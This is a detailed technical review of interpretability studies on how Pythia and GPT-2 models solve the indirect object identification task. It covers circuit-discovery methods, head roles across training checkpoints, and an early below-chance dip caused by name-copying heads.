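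The order of the layers may explain why the three heads differ. The earliest name movers, 8.2 and 8.10, are in the same layer as 8.9, and heads in the same layer can't affect one another. Head 8.9 therefore acts before any name mover has raised Mary's logit, when John has been mentioned twice and Mary once. Heads 9.1 and 9.5 act one layer later, after 8.2 and 8.10 have raised Mary's logit, so a head that suppresses whatever the model already predicts would lower Mary. Tigges and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they found that 9.1 and 9.5 pushed less strongly against the correct answer when the name movers were knocked out. That fits the explanation, because there would be less of a prediction to suppress.

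The explanation doesn't extend to head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium, which acts after most of the name movers but still lowers the repeated name.

The last difference is that Pythia's S-inhibition heads steer the name movers but not the copy suppression heads. GPT-2 Medium has a similar split, since mostly different heads steer 19.1 and the name movers. It is less clear whether GPT-2 small has one. Wang and colleagues describe its two harmful heads as sharing the name movers' properties except for what they write, which suggests that the same heads steer both groups. But the patching that identified the S-inhibition heads targeted only the name movers' queries.

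### Three ratios for comparing models

To compare models without matching individual heads, Tigges and colleagues calculated a ratio for each round of path patching. They divided the absolute effect of the heads with a recognised role by the absolute effect of all heads in that round.

| Stage | Heads counted as explained | Effect measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | name movers and copy suppression heads, including harmful ones | the logits |
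| Steering | S-inhibition heads | the name movers |
| Detecting the repeated name | induction and duplicate-token heads | the S-inhibition heads |

Suppose that patching the direct paths to the logits gives these results in a small model (all numbers invented):

| Head | Label | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | name mover | −1.5 |
| B | name mover | −0.9 |
| C | copy suppression | +0.6 |
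| D | none | −0.4 |
| all others | none | absolute values add up to 0.6 |

Heads A, B and C have a total absolute effect of 3.0, and all heads together have 4.0, so the first ratio is 75%.

The ratio measures influence rather than performance. Head C makes the model worse at the task, but its 0.6 counts towards the explained share. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless caption the ratios as the percentage of IOI performance that the heads explain. In the example, A, B and C have a net effect of 1.8 in favour of the correct name. If D and all the other unlabelled heads also help, they add 1.0, which is 36% of the new net effect of 2.8. The ratio leaves only 25% for them.

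Tigges and colleagues plotted the ratios for Pythia 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B, at the end of training and at earlier checkpoints where the circuit had already formed. The ratios were generally above 50% in all four models, and the ratio for the heads that write the answer was above 70%. All four models use name movers, copy suppression heads and S-inhibition heads. The plots do not include Pythia 1B, for which later work has reported contrary findings.

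Larger models also tend to have larger circuits. For IOI, the correlation between model size and the average number of components in the EAP-IG circuit was 0.72 across sizes from 70M upwards. Tigges and colleagues think this is because more heads share each role in a larger model. That is plausible, and Merullo and colleagues reached a similar view from GPT-2 Large and XL. But with at most six models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

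### How much the ratios establish

The results are strong evidence that a few heads produce most of the effect in the last stage. In Pythia 160M, seven of the 144 heads are labelled as name movers or copy suppression heads. If labels were unrelated to effect, these seven would account for about 5% of the total effect, but they account for over 70%. The second and third ratios also test how the heads are connected, because they count only effects that pass through the expected receivers. A model that had S-inhibition heads but didn't connect them to its name movers would score badly on the second ratio.

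The other heads may still matter, since a ratio of 55% leaves 45% of the influence at that stage to heads with no recognised role. The gaps also build up along the chain. If the shares simply multiplied, ratios of 75%, 55% and 55% would mean that known heads carry only about 23% of the influence traced through all three stages. The real effects won't combine so neatly, but much of the computation can remain unexplained even when all three ratios are fairly high. The unexplained part may also include individual heads that matter, like the two heads with no clear attention pattern that influence head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium.

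The cut-offs also matter, because a looser rule can raise the ratio but never lower it. In the invented example, if head D had a copy score of 12%, it would count as a name mover and the ratio would rise to 85%, with no change to the model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones everywhere still allows a fair comparison between checkpoints. That is reasonable for changes over time, but it helps less in deciding whether 55% is high, and they give no baseline, such as the ratio for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

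A baseline would be most useful for the third ratio. A value above 50% is impressive if the ratio counts only the three induction heads listed for Pythia 160M. But any head with an above-average score qualifies, so the ratio may include more heads than the published list. If a third of all heads qualified, they would account for about a third of the effect even if induction were unrelated to the task.

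Absolute values can also make a ratio too low, especially in a large model. Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 heads, compared with 144 in Pythia 160M. Without their signs, small random fluctuations in hundreds of irrelevant heads don't cancel out, so they increase the total for all heads. With only 70 prompts to average over, the effect could be noticeable. The ratios are therefore a rough guide to whether one size of model fits the account better than another.

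None of the three ratios measures the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads or how much the MLPs contribute. Tigges and colleagues also don't report knocking out everything except the 14 heads, a test that Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small's circuit. Their 80% requirement applies to the EAP-IG circuits, which include MLPs and which they chose by a different method. We therefore don't know how well Pythia 160M would do the task with only its listed heads.

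The weight-swapping test that Haklay and colleagues used on the GPT-2 models moderately supports the role labels in Pythia 160M. The published groups scored 0.10, compared with 0.21 for GPT-2 small and −0.24 for random groups of Pythia heads. Four of the seven groups contain a single head, and the usual version of this score gives such heads zero, so 0.10 probably understates how well the larger groups score. Haklay and colleagues also had AI systems group the heads. In the other four circuits they tested, groupings closer to the published one tended to score higher, but in Pythia 160M there was almost no relationship (a rank correlation of 0.03). The test therefore gives little reason to prefer the published grouping to the alternatives.

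There is less evidence for the larger models, because the paper gives their ratios but doesn't list their heads. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to this family. The similarity between Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small is therefore better evidence of universality than the similarity among the four Pythia sizes, even though it involves only two models.

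## Tracking the head roles across Pythia checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues searched for an IOI circuit at all 154 checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting 770 circuits are too many to trace by hand, so most of what we know about how the circuit develops depends on an automatic method and a few summary scores.

### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

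The search treats a model as a network whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching them one at a time would require a forward pass for each. Larger models have more edges and slower passes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, it calculates

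estimated effect = (corrupted output of *u* − clean output of *u*) × gradient at the input of *v*

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with *v*'s input. The calculation takes one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt.

The estimate can fail badly where the gradient is flat. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit facts stored in language models, attributes this to saturation, where a small change to a fully active component has almost no effect even if the output depends on that component. In an invented example, an edge carries the value 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises one-for-one with that value until the value reaches 2, then levels off. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers the logit difference by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP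 gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a method called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the prompts' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) in five equal steps, ending at the clean prompt. If the edge's value in the example changes in proportion, it is 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and then 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. The score is (0 − 4) × 0.4 = −1.6, which is close to the true effect of −2.

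Tigges and colleagues ranked the edges by absolute score on their 70 IOI prompts, so edges that hurt performance could also enter the circuit. To test a candidate circuit, they ran the clean prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the swapped prompt. They used a binary search between one edge and 5% of all edges to look for the smallest circuit that met their 80% target. This search is reliable only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse. Harmful edges can make it worse, so the circuit the search finds may not be the smallest.

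IOI is also one of the harder tasks for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues found that the method's IOI circuits in GPT-2 small levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they scored edges by logit difference. Circuits chosen by actually patching every edge soon passed 80%. The corrupted prompts in these tests replaced S2 with a third name, so the result may not hold for swapped prompts. Still, we would need to know how often the Pythia search reached its 5% limit without finding a good enough circuit, which Tigges and colleagues don't report.

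The 80% target also makes little sense before a model can do the task. The logit difference is then near zero, so 80% of it is near zero too, and almost any set of edges might meet the target. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful.

### From circuits to role scores

At each checkpoint, the researchers scored every head in the circuit for each role, using the copy score for name movers and the copy suppression score for copy suppression heads. They added up the scores for each role and normalised the sums across checkpoints, so that each model has a curve on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented copy scores, and dividing by the highest sum, the calculation looks like this:

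| Step | Copy scores of heads in the circuit | Sum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 143,000 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The final drop occurs because one head left the circuit, although the remaining heads copy as well as before. A rise can also be misleading. If the search first selected a head at step 3,000, that head would appear to have just learned to copy names, even if it could already do so.

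An earlier workshop version of the paper provides a partial check. In it, Tigges and colleagues plotted one head for each role in each model, choosing the head in the circuit that showed the behaviour earliest. They report the same timings in both versions, so the timings don't seem to depend on summing scores over a changing set of heads.

Normalising also removes information about how strongly the heads suppress copying, since a model whose heads barely do so still gets a curve that reaches 1. In Pythia 160M, for example, the plotted copy suppression scores of individual heads stay below 0.6%, while the workshop paper's axis for comparing the models is marked up to 40%.

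A more basic limitation of the copy score is that it doesn't measure which name a head attends to. A head that copied the repeated name on every IOI prompt could get a perfect score, and Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models briefly prefer the repeated name at around steps 1,000 to 2,000. So a rising name mover curve shows that heads are learning to copy names, but not that they are choosing the right one.

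### When the roles appear

The roles appear within the first few percent of training:

| Role | Tokens seen when it appears | Task whose circuit supplied the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | soon after 2 billion, in most models | greater-than |
| Name mover | 2 to 8 billion | IOI |
| Copy suppression | about the same period, at varying speeds | IOI |
| S-inhibition, duplicate-token, previous-token | no curve published | – |

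The induction result agrees with earlier research, which found that induction heads form at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of many sizes. But the curve comes from heads in the greater-than circuit, so it doesn't directly show when the induction heads used for IOI formed. The missing curve for S-inhibition heads is a bigger gap, because these heads make the name movers attend to the right name.

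Name movers appear during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Tigges and colleagues are reasonably sure that the name movers and copy suppression heads are responsible for that rise. Their path patching supports this for later checkpoints, where these heads have most of the direct effect on the logits. For the period when the behaviour first appears, the only evidence is that the heads and the behaviour emerge at about the same time. Many other parts of the model are also changing quickly at that stage, presumably including the S-inhibition heads.

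Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learn IOI fastest, while the larger 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models have learning curves more like that of Pythia 160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit on how quickly the necessary heads, and therefore the behaviour, can emerge. They didn't search for circuits in the two largest models, so they couldn't check whether the heads also form later in those models.

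They found a similar limit on learning speed in four sets of multiple-choice questions, including ARC Easy, which contains school science questions. Final performance can still improve with model size. Biderman and colleagues report that final accuracy on ARC Easy rises from 43.5% in Pythia 160M to 70.2% in Pythia 12B. On IOI, however, all the models that learn the task end up with about the same logit difference.

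How exact is the agreement between sizes? In Pythia, 2 to 8 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 950 to 3,800. These are the saved checkpoints around that period:

| Step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion |
| 4,000 | 8.39 billion |

About four checkpoints cover the whole period, and the one at step 4,000 is slightly outside it. Suppose name movers form at step 1,050 in one model and step 1,950 in another. Both would first show up at step 2,000, although the second model needed almost twice as much training. If name movers and IOI performance both appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the checkpoints also can't show which came first.

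"The same time" is therefore accurate relative to the whole run, because 6 billion tokens is only 2% of the 300 billion. But the top of the range is four times the bottom, so the models could still differ greatly in relative terms. More frequent checkpoints would help, such as those Dahiya and Blondin used from a separately trained 160M model, which are 50 steps apart around this period.

### Task frequency as an explanation

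Tigges and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models learn IOI at similar times because they all trained on the same text and so encountered the relevant patterns equally often. They draw on the quantization model of neural scaling, in which models learn separate skills in order of how often each skill is useful. On this theory, models trained on the same text should learn skills in about the same order.

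The shared text fits this explanation but also makes it hard to test. At step 2,000, any two of these models have trained on exactly the same text and had the same number of weight updates. The similar timing could therefore come from how common the pattern is, a particular stretch of text, or the number of updates. We can't separate these possibilities with only one data order and one batch size.

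Changing how often IOI-like sentences appear in training would be a better test. Biderman and colleagues made a similar change to study gender bias, retraining Pythia models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training. An IOI experiment could make sentences with repeated names rarer from the start and check whether name movers form later. Tigges and colleagues didn't run such an experiment or report how common IOI-like sentences are in the training text.

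Frequency may also not be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models learn IOI more slowly than the 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same text. A possible reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The two largest models used a peak rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for Pythia 160M. But the learning rate can't explain everything either, because Pythia 160M has the highest rate of the four and still learns slowly. Perhaps extra capacity speeds up learning in the smaller models, while the lower learning rate cancels some of that benefit in the largest ones.

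Second, models trained on the same text may still learn other tasks at different times. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more accurate on problems whose terms were common in the training text. Smaller models mostly never developed this link between frequency and accuracy. A pattern's frequency may determine when a model learns it only if the model is large enough to learn it easily, and every size but the smallest seems large enough for IOI.

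### Heads that change jobs

After a model learns the task, its performance stays roughly constant while the behavior of individual heads changes. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 begins to copy names after about 4 billion tokens (around step 1,900) and abruptly stops at about 30 billion (around step 14,300). Tigges and colleagues describe this as a name mover losing its function.

It is doubtful whether head 4.6 was ever a full name mover. At the end of training, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 6 and 7, so a head in layer 4 can't receive their output. Unless heads in earlier layers performed S-inhibition at that stage of training, nothing like the usual mechanism could have directed 4.6 to the right name. Head 4.6 is also classified as an induction head in the final circuit. Induction heads normally copy the token they attend to, so 4.6 may always have been an induction head and scored well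 on copying names for that reason. In IOI, an induction head only has to pass on information about the repeated name, so it could lose the ability to copy and still be part of the circuit.

Successor heads are a clearer example. They make the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and contribute to the greater-than task. In Pythia 160M, the main successor head, 5.9, loses this behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 gets better at it. Head 11.0 seems to take over from 5.9 while performance stays stable.

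Tigges and colleagues think the compensation may be related to self-repair, in which some heads change their output when others fail, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Self-repair normally happens within a single forward pass, whereas these changes happen over thousands of training steps. Ordinary training alone could produce them, because a drop in performance increases the loss, and training then adjusts other heads to reduce it.

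### Circuit membership and size

Tigges and colleagues measured turnover across the whole circuit using Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no nodes in common to 1 for identical circuits. If one checkpoint's circuit contains nodes A, B, C and D, and a later one contains B, C, D, E and F, they share three nodes out of six, so the similarity is 0.5.

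The researchers measured each circuit's overlap with those from earlier checkpoints and smoothed the results by averaging each new value with the previous smoothed one. For example, if the previous smoothed value is 0.8 and the new value is 0.4, the plotted value is 0.6. Even after smoothing, the overlap fluctuates, especially in the 70M and 160M models. Larger models have higher average overlap and fewer sharp drops. Each model's circuit also gradually becomes more like its final one, but nodes continue to enter and leave throughout training.

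Some of this turnover probably comes from the measurement. The size of the circuit also fluctuates, which alone can reduce the overlap. If a circuit grows from 40 nodes to 80 and keeps all the original ones, the similarity is only 0.5. Nodes close to the cut-off can also enter or leave after a tiny change in their scores. When the researchers compared edges and weighted them by importance, the similarity to the final circuit rose more smoothly and stayed high, which suggests that much of the turnover involves weak connections. Running the search twice on the same checkpoint with different prompts would show how much of the turnover is noise, but the paper doesn't include this test.

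The learning rate may also explain part of the pattern. Larger Pythia models use lower rates, so their weights may change less between checkpoints. The rate also falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, which would make any circuit look more stable at later checkpoints.

Moderate overlap between circuits is hard to interpret. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small by running each circuit on the other's task. The circuits for naming the country of a capital city and for naming the category of an object had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61% of the reference performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit achieved only 20% on the category task. The circuits for two versions of the greater-than task had only slightly more overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task. So an overlap of about 0.6 between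 two checkpoints could mean that the mechanism is the same or that it has changed considerably. Testing one checkpoint's circuit in another would be more informative, and this is possible within a single training run because each head number refers to the same head at every checkpoint.

Tigges and colleagues averaged each model's circuit size over all checkpoints. The correlation with model size, already doubtful for IOI, varies between tasks:

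| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 |
| IOI | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 |

With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than correlation does. The IOI average also includes early circuits that the researchers don't consider meaningful and every circuit from Pythia 70M, which never learns the task and has the smallest circuits.

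Even if the trend is real, it may depend more on the number of heads than on the number of parameters. Counting heads and MLPs, Pythia 160M has 156 nodes and Pythia 2.8B has 1,056, so more nodes could share a role in the larger model. Comparing the 410M and 1.4B models would help separate the two explanations, because they have the same number of layers and heads but differ more than threefold in parameters. If their circuits are about the same size, the number of heads is the more likely cause.

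### The path patching ratios

If heads gain and lose roles during training, the model might also change how it does the task. To check, Tigges and colleagues recalculated their three path patching ratios at later checkpoints. Each ratio measures how much of the effect at one stage comes from heads with a known role. The team used every available checkpoint for Pythia 160M and about a third of them for the 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B models. The ratios stayed roughly level in all four models, with no large shifts when individual heads changed roles.

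This is the best evidence that the circuit's general organisation lasts longer than its individual heads. The researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so a ratio can stay level even if different heads fill the roles, but it would fall if heads of an unknown type took over. The ratios are therefore stronger evidence of continuity than the node overlap, which falls whenever one name mover replaces another.

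But a steady ratio doesn't rule out a change in method. The ratio for writing the answer combines name movers with copy suppression heads, so it could stay at 75% even if a model went from mostly raising the correct name's logit to mostly lowering the wrong one's. Similarly, the ratio for detecting the repeated name combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads. Separate curves for each role would show such shifts, but the paper doesn't provide them.

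The ratios also don't cover the period when the circuit was forming, because the researchers calculated them only after every type of head had appeared. This excludes any checkpoint where the model did the task without one of those types. The plots begin between 20 and 30 billion tokens, long after the name movers appear at 2 to 8 billion. Head 4.6 stops copying names at about 30 billion, so the most striking change in Pythia 160M's IOI heads falls near the start of the measured period.

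Tigges and colleagues don't explain the gap between when the name movers emerge and when the ratio plots start. Perhaps a role with no published emergence curve, such as S-inhibition, met its criteria much later than the others. In that case, the models may have been doing IOI for more than 10 billion tokens before the full circuit was in place.

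## Interventions on early checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues applied path patching only to checkpoints where the circuit had already formed. In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin studied the earlier period, when Pythia models are still learning IOI. They changed activations and weights inside early checkpoints and measured how this affected the model's preference between the two names. They found that the models get worse at the task before they get better, partly because some heads copy the repeated name.

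### The dip below chance

An untrained model doesn't systematically favor either name, so its forced-choice accuracy starts near 50%. In Pythia, it then falls well below 50% before rising to almost 100%. Dahiya and Blondin call the lowest point the floor. Accuracy at the floor is 31.7% in Pythia 160M and 29.3% in Pythia 410M, both at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), and 36.3% in Pythia 1B at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens).

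At this stage the models rarely predict either name. At the 160M floor, the model gives the repeated name about twice the average probability of the correct name (2.4% versus 1.2%), but its top choice is some other word on almost 99% of prompts.

The dip does not appear in the model's general performance. Loss, the average error in predicting the next token, fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000 on a fixed sample of Pythia's training corpus.

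The dip also appears in other training runs. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more 160M models from the PolyPythias: three with a different overall seed, three with a different data order and three with different starting weights. All nine fell below chance, with floors between 14.7% and 36.3% (mean 27.7%), so a particular stretch of training text can't be the cause. The paper doesn't say at which step each run reached its floor, so these runs confirm the dip but not its timing. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that models with different seeds start giving non-random answers to other benchmarks at around step 1,000, so many abilities are forming in this period.

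New names and sentence templates made little difference, and accuracy in Pythia 160M reached a low of 34.2%. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, accuracy at the low point was 2.9%.

The official checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the main uncertainty is exactly when the floor occurs. Pythia 1B's floor is at the first checkpoint after step 512, so its true minimum could be anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000. To locate the floor more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160M model (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, 2026). They saved it every 50 steps up to step 3,000, then every 200 steps until the run ended at step 10,000. Its floor is at step 2,850. The official 160M model's true minimum could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the two runs' true minima may be closer together than their recorded floors.

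### Disrupting the second mention

To find where the wrong preference comes from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at S2, the second "John", in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M. They took the replacement from a prompt that differs only in having "Alice" at that position.

The information at S2 pushes the early model towards the wrong name and the fully trained model towards the right one. At the checkpoint where the logit difference is lowest, disrupting this information raised the difference from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, the same intervention lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. In both cases, the disrupted model gives the two names similar logits.

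Random numbers of the same overall size had nearly the same effect as the "Alice" replacement, so the effect comes from removing what was at S2 and not from adding a new name. The same random replacement at other positions never changed from helpful to harmful:

| Position replaced | Change at the floor | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| S1 | +2.152 | +2.079 |
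| IO | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after S1 | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The growing importance of the token after S1 fits the known circuit, in which induction heads read from that position.

Replacing the whole residual stream at S2 removes the name, any signal that the name is a repeat, and everything else stored there, so it can't show which of these matters. Dahiya and Blondin therefore tested two more specific explanations. One is that the model detects the match between S1 and S2 and gives the matching name an extra boost. If so, two mentions should raise a name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. They raised it by less, and in official Pythia 160M the increase was 1.05 below that sum.

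The other explanation is that a signal for "this name is a repeat" directly causes the wrong preference. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that a simple classifier using the activations at S2 detected whether the name was a repeat with 99% accuracy during the dip, but the same kind of classifier reached about 89% even on an untrained model. In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction that such a classifier uses. The model's accuracy fell further, from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%, so this signal doesn't make the early model prefer John and, if anything, already helps slightly.

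### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin next replaced the output of each head in turn. They kept the heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely and raised its logit relative to both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. They then tested this set, unchanged, on names and templates they hadn't used to choose it.

The main test replaced each selected head's output at END with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats. The average covers many names in both orders, so it doesn't insert a particular competing name, as an output from a single prompt could. This replacement improved the logit difference at the floor of all four models.

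This shows that the heads hurt performance, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the values these heads read at S1, using values from a prompt with a different name there. The prompt itself, including S2, stayed the same. If the heads copy the name at S1, their output should switch to the substituted name, and it did:

| Model | Heads selected | Averaging their outputs: logit difference | Changing the name at S1: repeated name's logit | Changing the name at S1: substituted name's logit |
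|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Retrained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

The copying result is clear in every model. The evidence that copying causes the dip is strongest in official Pythia 160M, where the gain from averaging is about as large as the original deficit of 0.753, although the two were measured on different prompts. In the retrained model, the 95% interval for the gain barely excludes zero (0.004 to 0.362). These intervals are based on only three or four sentence templates.

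As a control, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 sets of other heads with similar attention, output size and effect on the repeated name. In official Pythia 160M, none improved the logit difference by more than 0.056, compared with 1.092 for the selected heads on the same prompts. In the retrained model, the best control set improved it by 0.316, almost as much as the selected heads (0.319). The comparison also favours the selected heads, because they include every head that passed the initial test and the controls could contain only heads that had failed it.

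Five of the 21 heads in official Pythia 160M (4.6, 4.11, 6.6, 8.2 and 10.7) are also among the 14 heads that Tigges and colleagues found at the end of training, whereas chance alone would give about two. Heads 8.2 and 10.7 end up as name movers, but at the floor 10.7 is among the five heads whose direct effect most strongly raises the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

Head 4.6 is also one of those five. Its copy score starts to rise at about 4 billion tokens, just as the model is getting IOI wrong, which supports the suspicion that 4.6 was never a name mover in the usual sense.

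In official Pythia 160M, the set of copying heads that hurts performance early in training eventually helps it, as we would expect if some of these heads become name movers that other heads steer towards the correct name.

### The suppressing head

To find out what ends the dip, Dahiya and Blondin first replaced each head's output in the finished models with its average. In each model, they selected the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. These were head 8.9 in Pythia 160M, 12.12 in Pythia 410M and 11.0 in Pythia 1B. All three attend from END to S2, and their outputs lower the repeated name's logit.

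Haklay and colleagues also list head 8.9 as the helpful copy suppression head in the circuit from Tigges and colleagues, so two studies with different methods picked out the same head.

Head 8.9 is almost inactive at step 2,000, when it places 0.9% of its attention on S2. That share rises to 84.9% at step 3,000 and 93.4% at the end of training. Its direct effect, measured as the component of its output along the repeated name's logit direction, grows in magnitude more slowly, from −0.03 at step 2,000 to −1.34 at step 3,000, −4.59 at step 5,000 and −6.22 at the end.

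Activity that rises as performance recovers could still be a coincidence. Dahiya and Blondin therefore transplanted the finished head's weights into the same head at the floor checkpoint and left the rest of the early model unchanged. In Pythia 160M, the result was:

- **Whole improvement during training:** from −0.753 to +3.790, or 4.543.
- **Improvement from the transplant:** from −0.753 to +0.849, or 1.602.
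- **Share of the gap closed:** 1.602 / 4.543 = 35.3%.

The transplant also raised forced-choice accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. The other two sizes improved as well:

| | 160M (8.9) | 410M (12.12) | 1B (11.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| After the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| At the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
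| Finished model with the head's output averaged | +1.131 | +1.337 | +1.634 |

The transplanted weights from step 143,000 still work in a model from step 2,000, so the early model must already provide most of what the head needs to find S2.

The last row of the table shows that without 8.9, the finished 160M model still prefers the correct name and gets 78% of prompts right, so other parts of the model have also changed since the floor. Averaging 8.9's output causes a loss of 2.659 in the finished model, more than the 1.602 that the head adds to the early one. In Pythia 410M, the gain in the early model (2.578) is larger than the loss in the finished one (1.755), perhaps because other heads in the finished model partly compensate when 12.12 is missing.

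Several controls support the transplant result. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap in the three models, even though it used eight times as many finished heads. Multiplying the output of the early head 8.9 by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the early head isn't a weak version of the finished one. At 410M, adding the finished weights of the eight heads that most strongly raise the correct name increased the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%.

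It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from lowering John's logit directly, because the transplant measures the head's total effect, including any influence on later heads. Head 8.9 attends from END to S2, as S-inhibition heads do, and two of Pythia 160M's name movers are in later layers. Path patching from 8.9 to the logits and to those name movers would separate the direct and indirect effects, but Dahiya and Blondin didn't do this.

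Tracing a head from the final checkpoint back through training also can't rule out that other heads did the same job earlier. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared induction heads when they first formed with those at the end of training, in three models of about 1 billion active parameters, and found an overlap of only about a third. If the heads that do suppression change as much, the trace of head 8.9 shows when that head became active, not when suppression began.

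In the retrained 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin also applied the same replacement to the copying heads and to a larger group of 15 suppressing heads chosen at the end of the run. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, but the suppressing heads weren't reliably helpful until step 6,000, more than 3,000 steps after the floor. Either something else began the recovery, or the test was too noisy to detect suppression sooner.

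### Other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin ran simpler tests on other models. In some, they replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. In others, they replaced the residual stream at S2 or changed the second name in the prompt itself.

| Model | Early score | What they replaced | Early effect | Effect at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
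| Pythia 70M | logit difference −2.327 | first MLP's output | +1.808 | not tested |
| Pythia 1.4B | logit difference −0.517 | first MLP's output | +0.371 | not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.7% accuracy | second name in the prompt | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32.3% accuracy | residual stream at S2 | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia 12B | 42.0% accuracy | residual stream at S2 | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| Mistral GPT-2 small, Alias | logit difference −1.475 | first MLP's output | +1.123 | −4.081 |
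| Mistral GPT-2 small, Battlestar | logit difference −1.741 | first MLP's output | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| OLMo-1B | 43.7% accuracy | residual stream at S2 | +0.045 | −5.137 |

Removing information about the repetition helps every model early in training, and it hurts every model that the researchers tested again at the end. This is good evidence that the information commonly changes from harmful to helpful, but it gives little indication of which heads cause the change. Dahiya and Blondin don't conclude that the models share one circuit, and they limit their detailed account of copying and suppression to Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B.

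The two GPT-2 runs come closest to that account. In each, Dahiya and Blondin took the head that was most important at the end of training (10.10 in Alias and 10.7 in Battlestar) and replaced its output at step 1,500, which changed the logit difference by only about −0.002. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 1.928 in Alias and 1.506 in Battlestar. They call these suppressing heads, but selected them only because replacing them hurts performance. Replacing a name mover could also hurt performance, and the paper doesn't give the attention patterns that would show which kind of head these are.

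The OLMo evidence is the weakest. It comes from one early checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, so it can't show accuracy falling and then recovering. The early effect of 0.045 is also small next to the model's logit difference of −0.220. This may be because the checkpoint is too early. In a later 1-billion-parameter OLMo release, Xu found that induction heads first passed the detection threshold at about 23 billion tokens. If the older model develops at a similar pace, its lowest accuracy may come well after 4 billion tokens. This can't be tested in OLMoE, because its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads.

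Performance also dips on some other tasks. In a factual recall task, the prompt gives the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first capital again. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, fell to 8.3% at step 3,000 and ended at 91.7%. Subject-verb agreement showed no comparable reversal.

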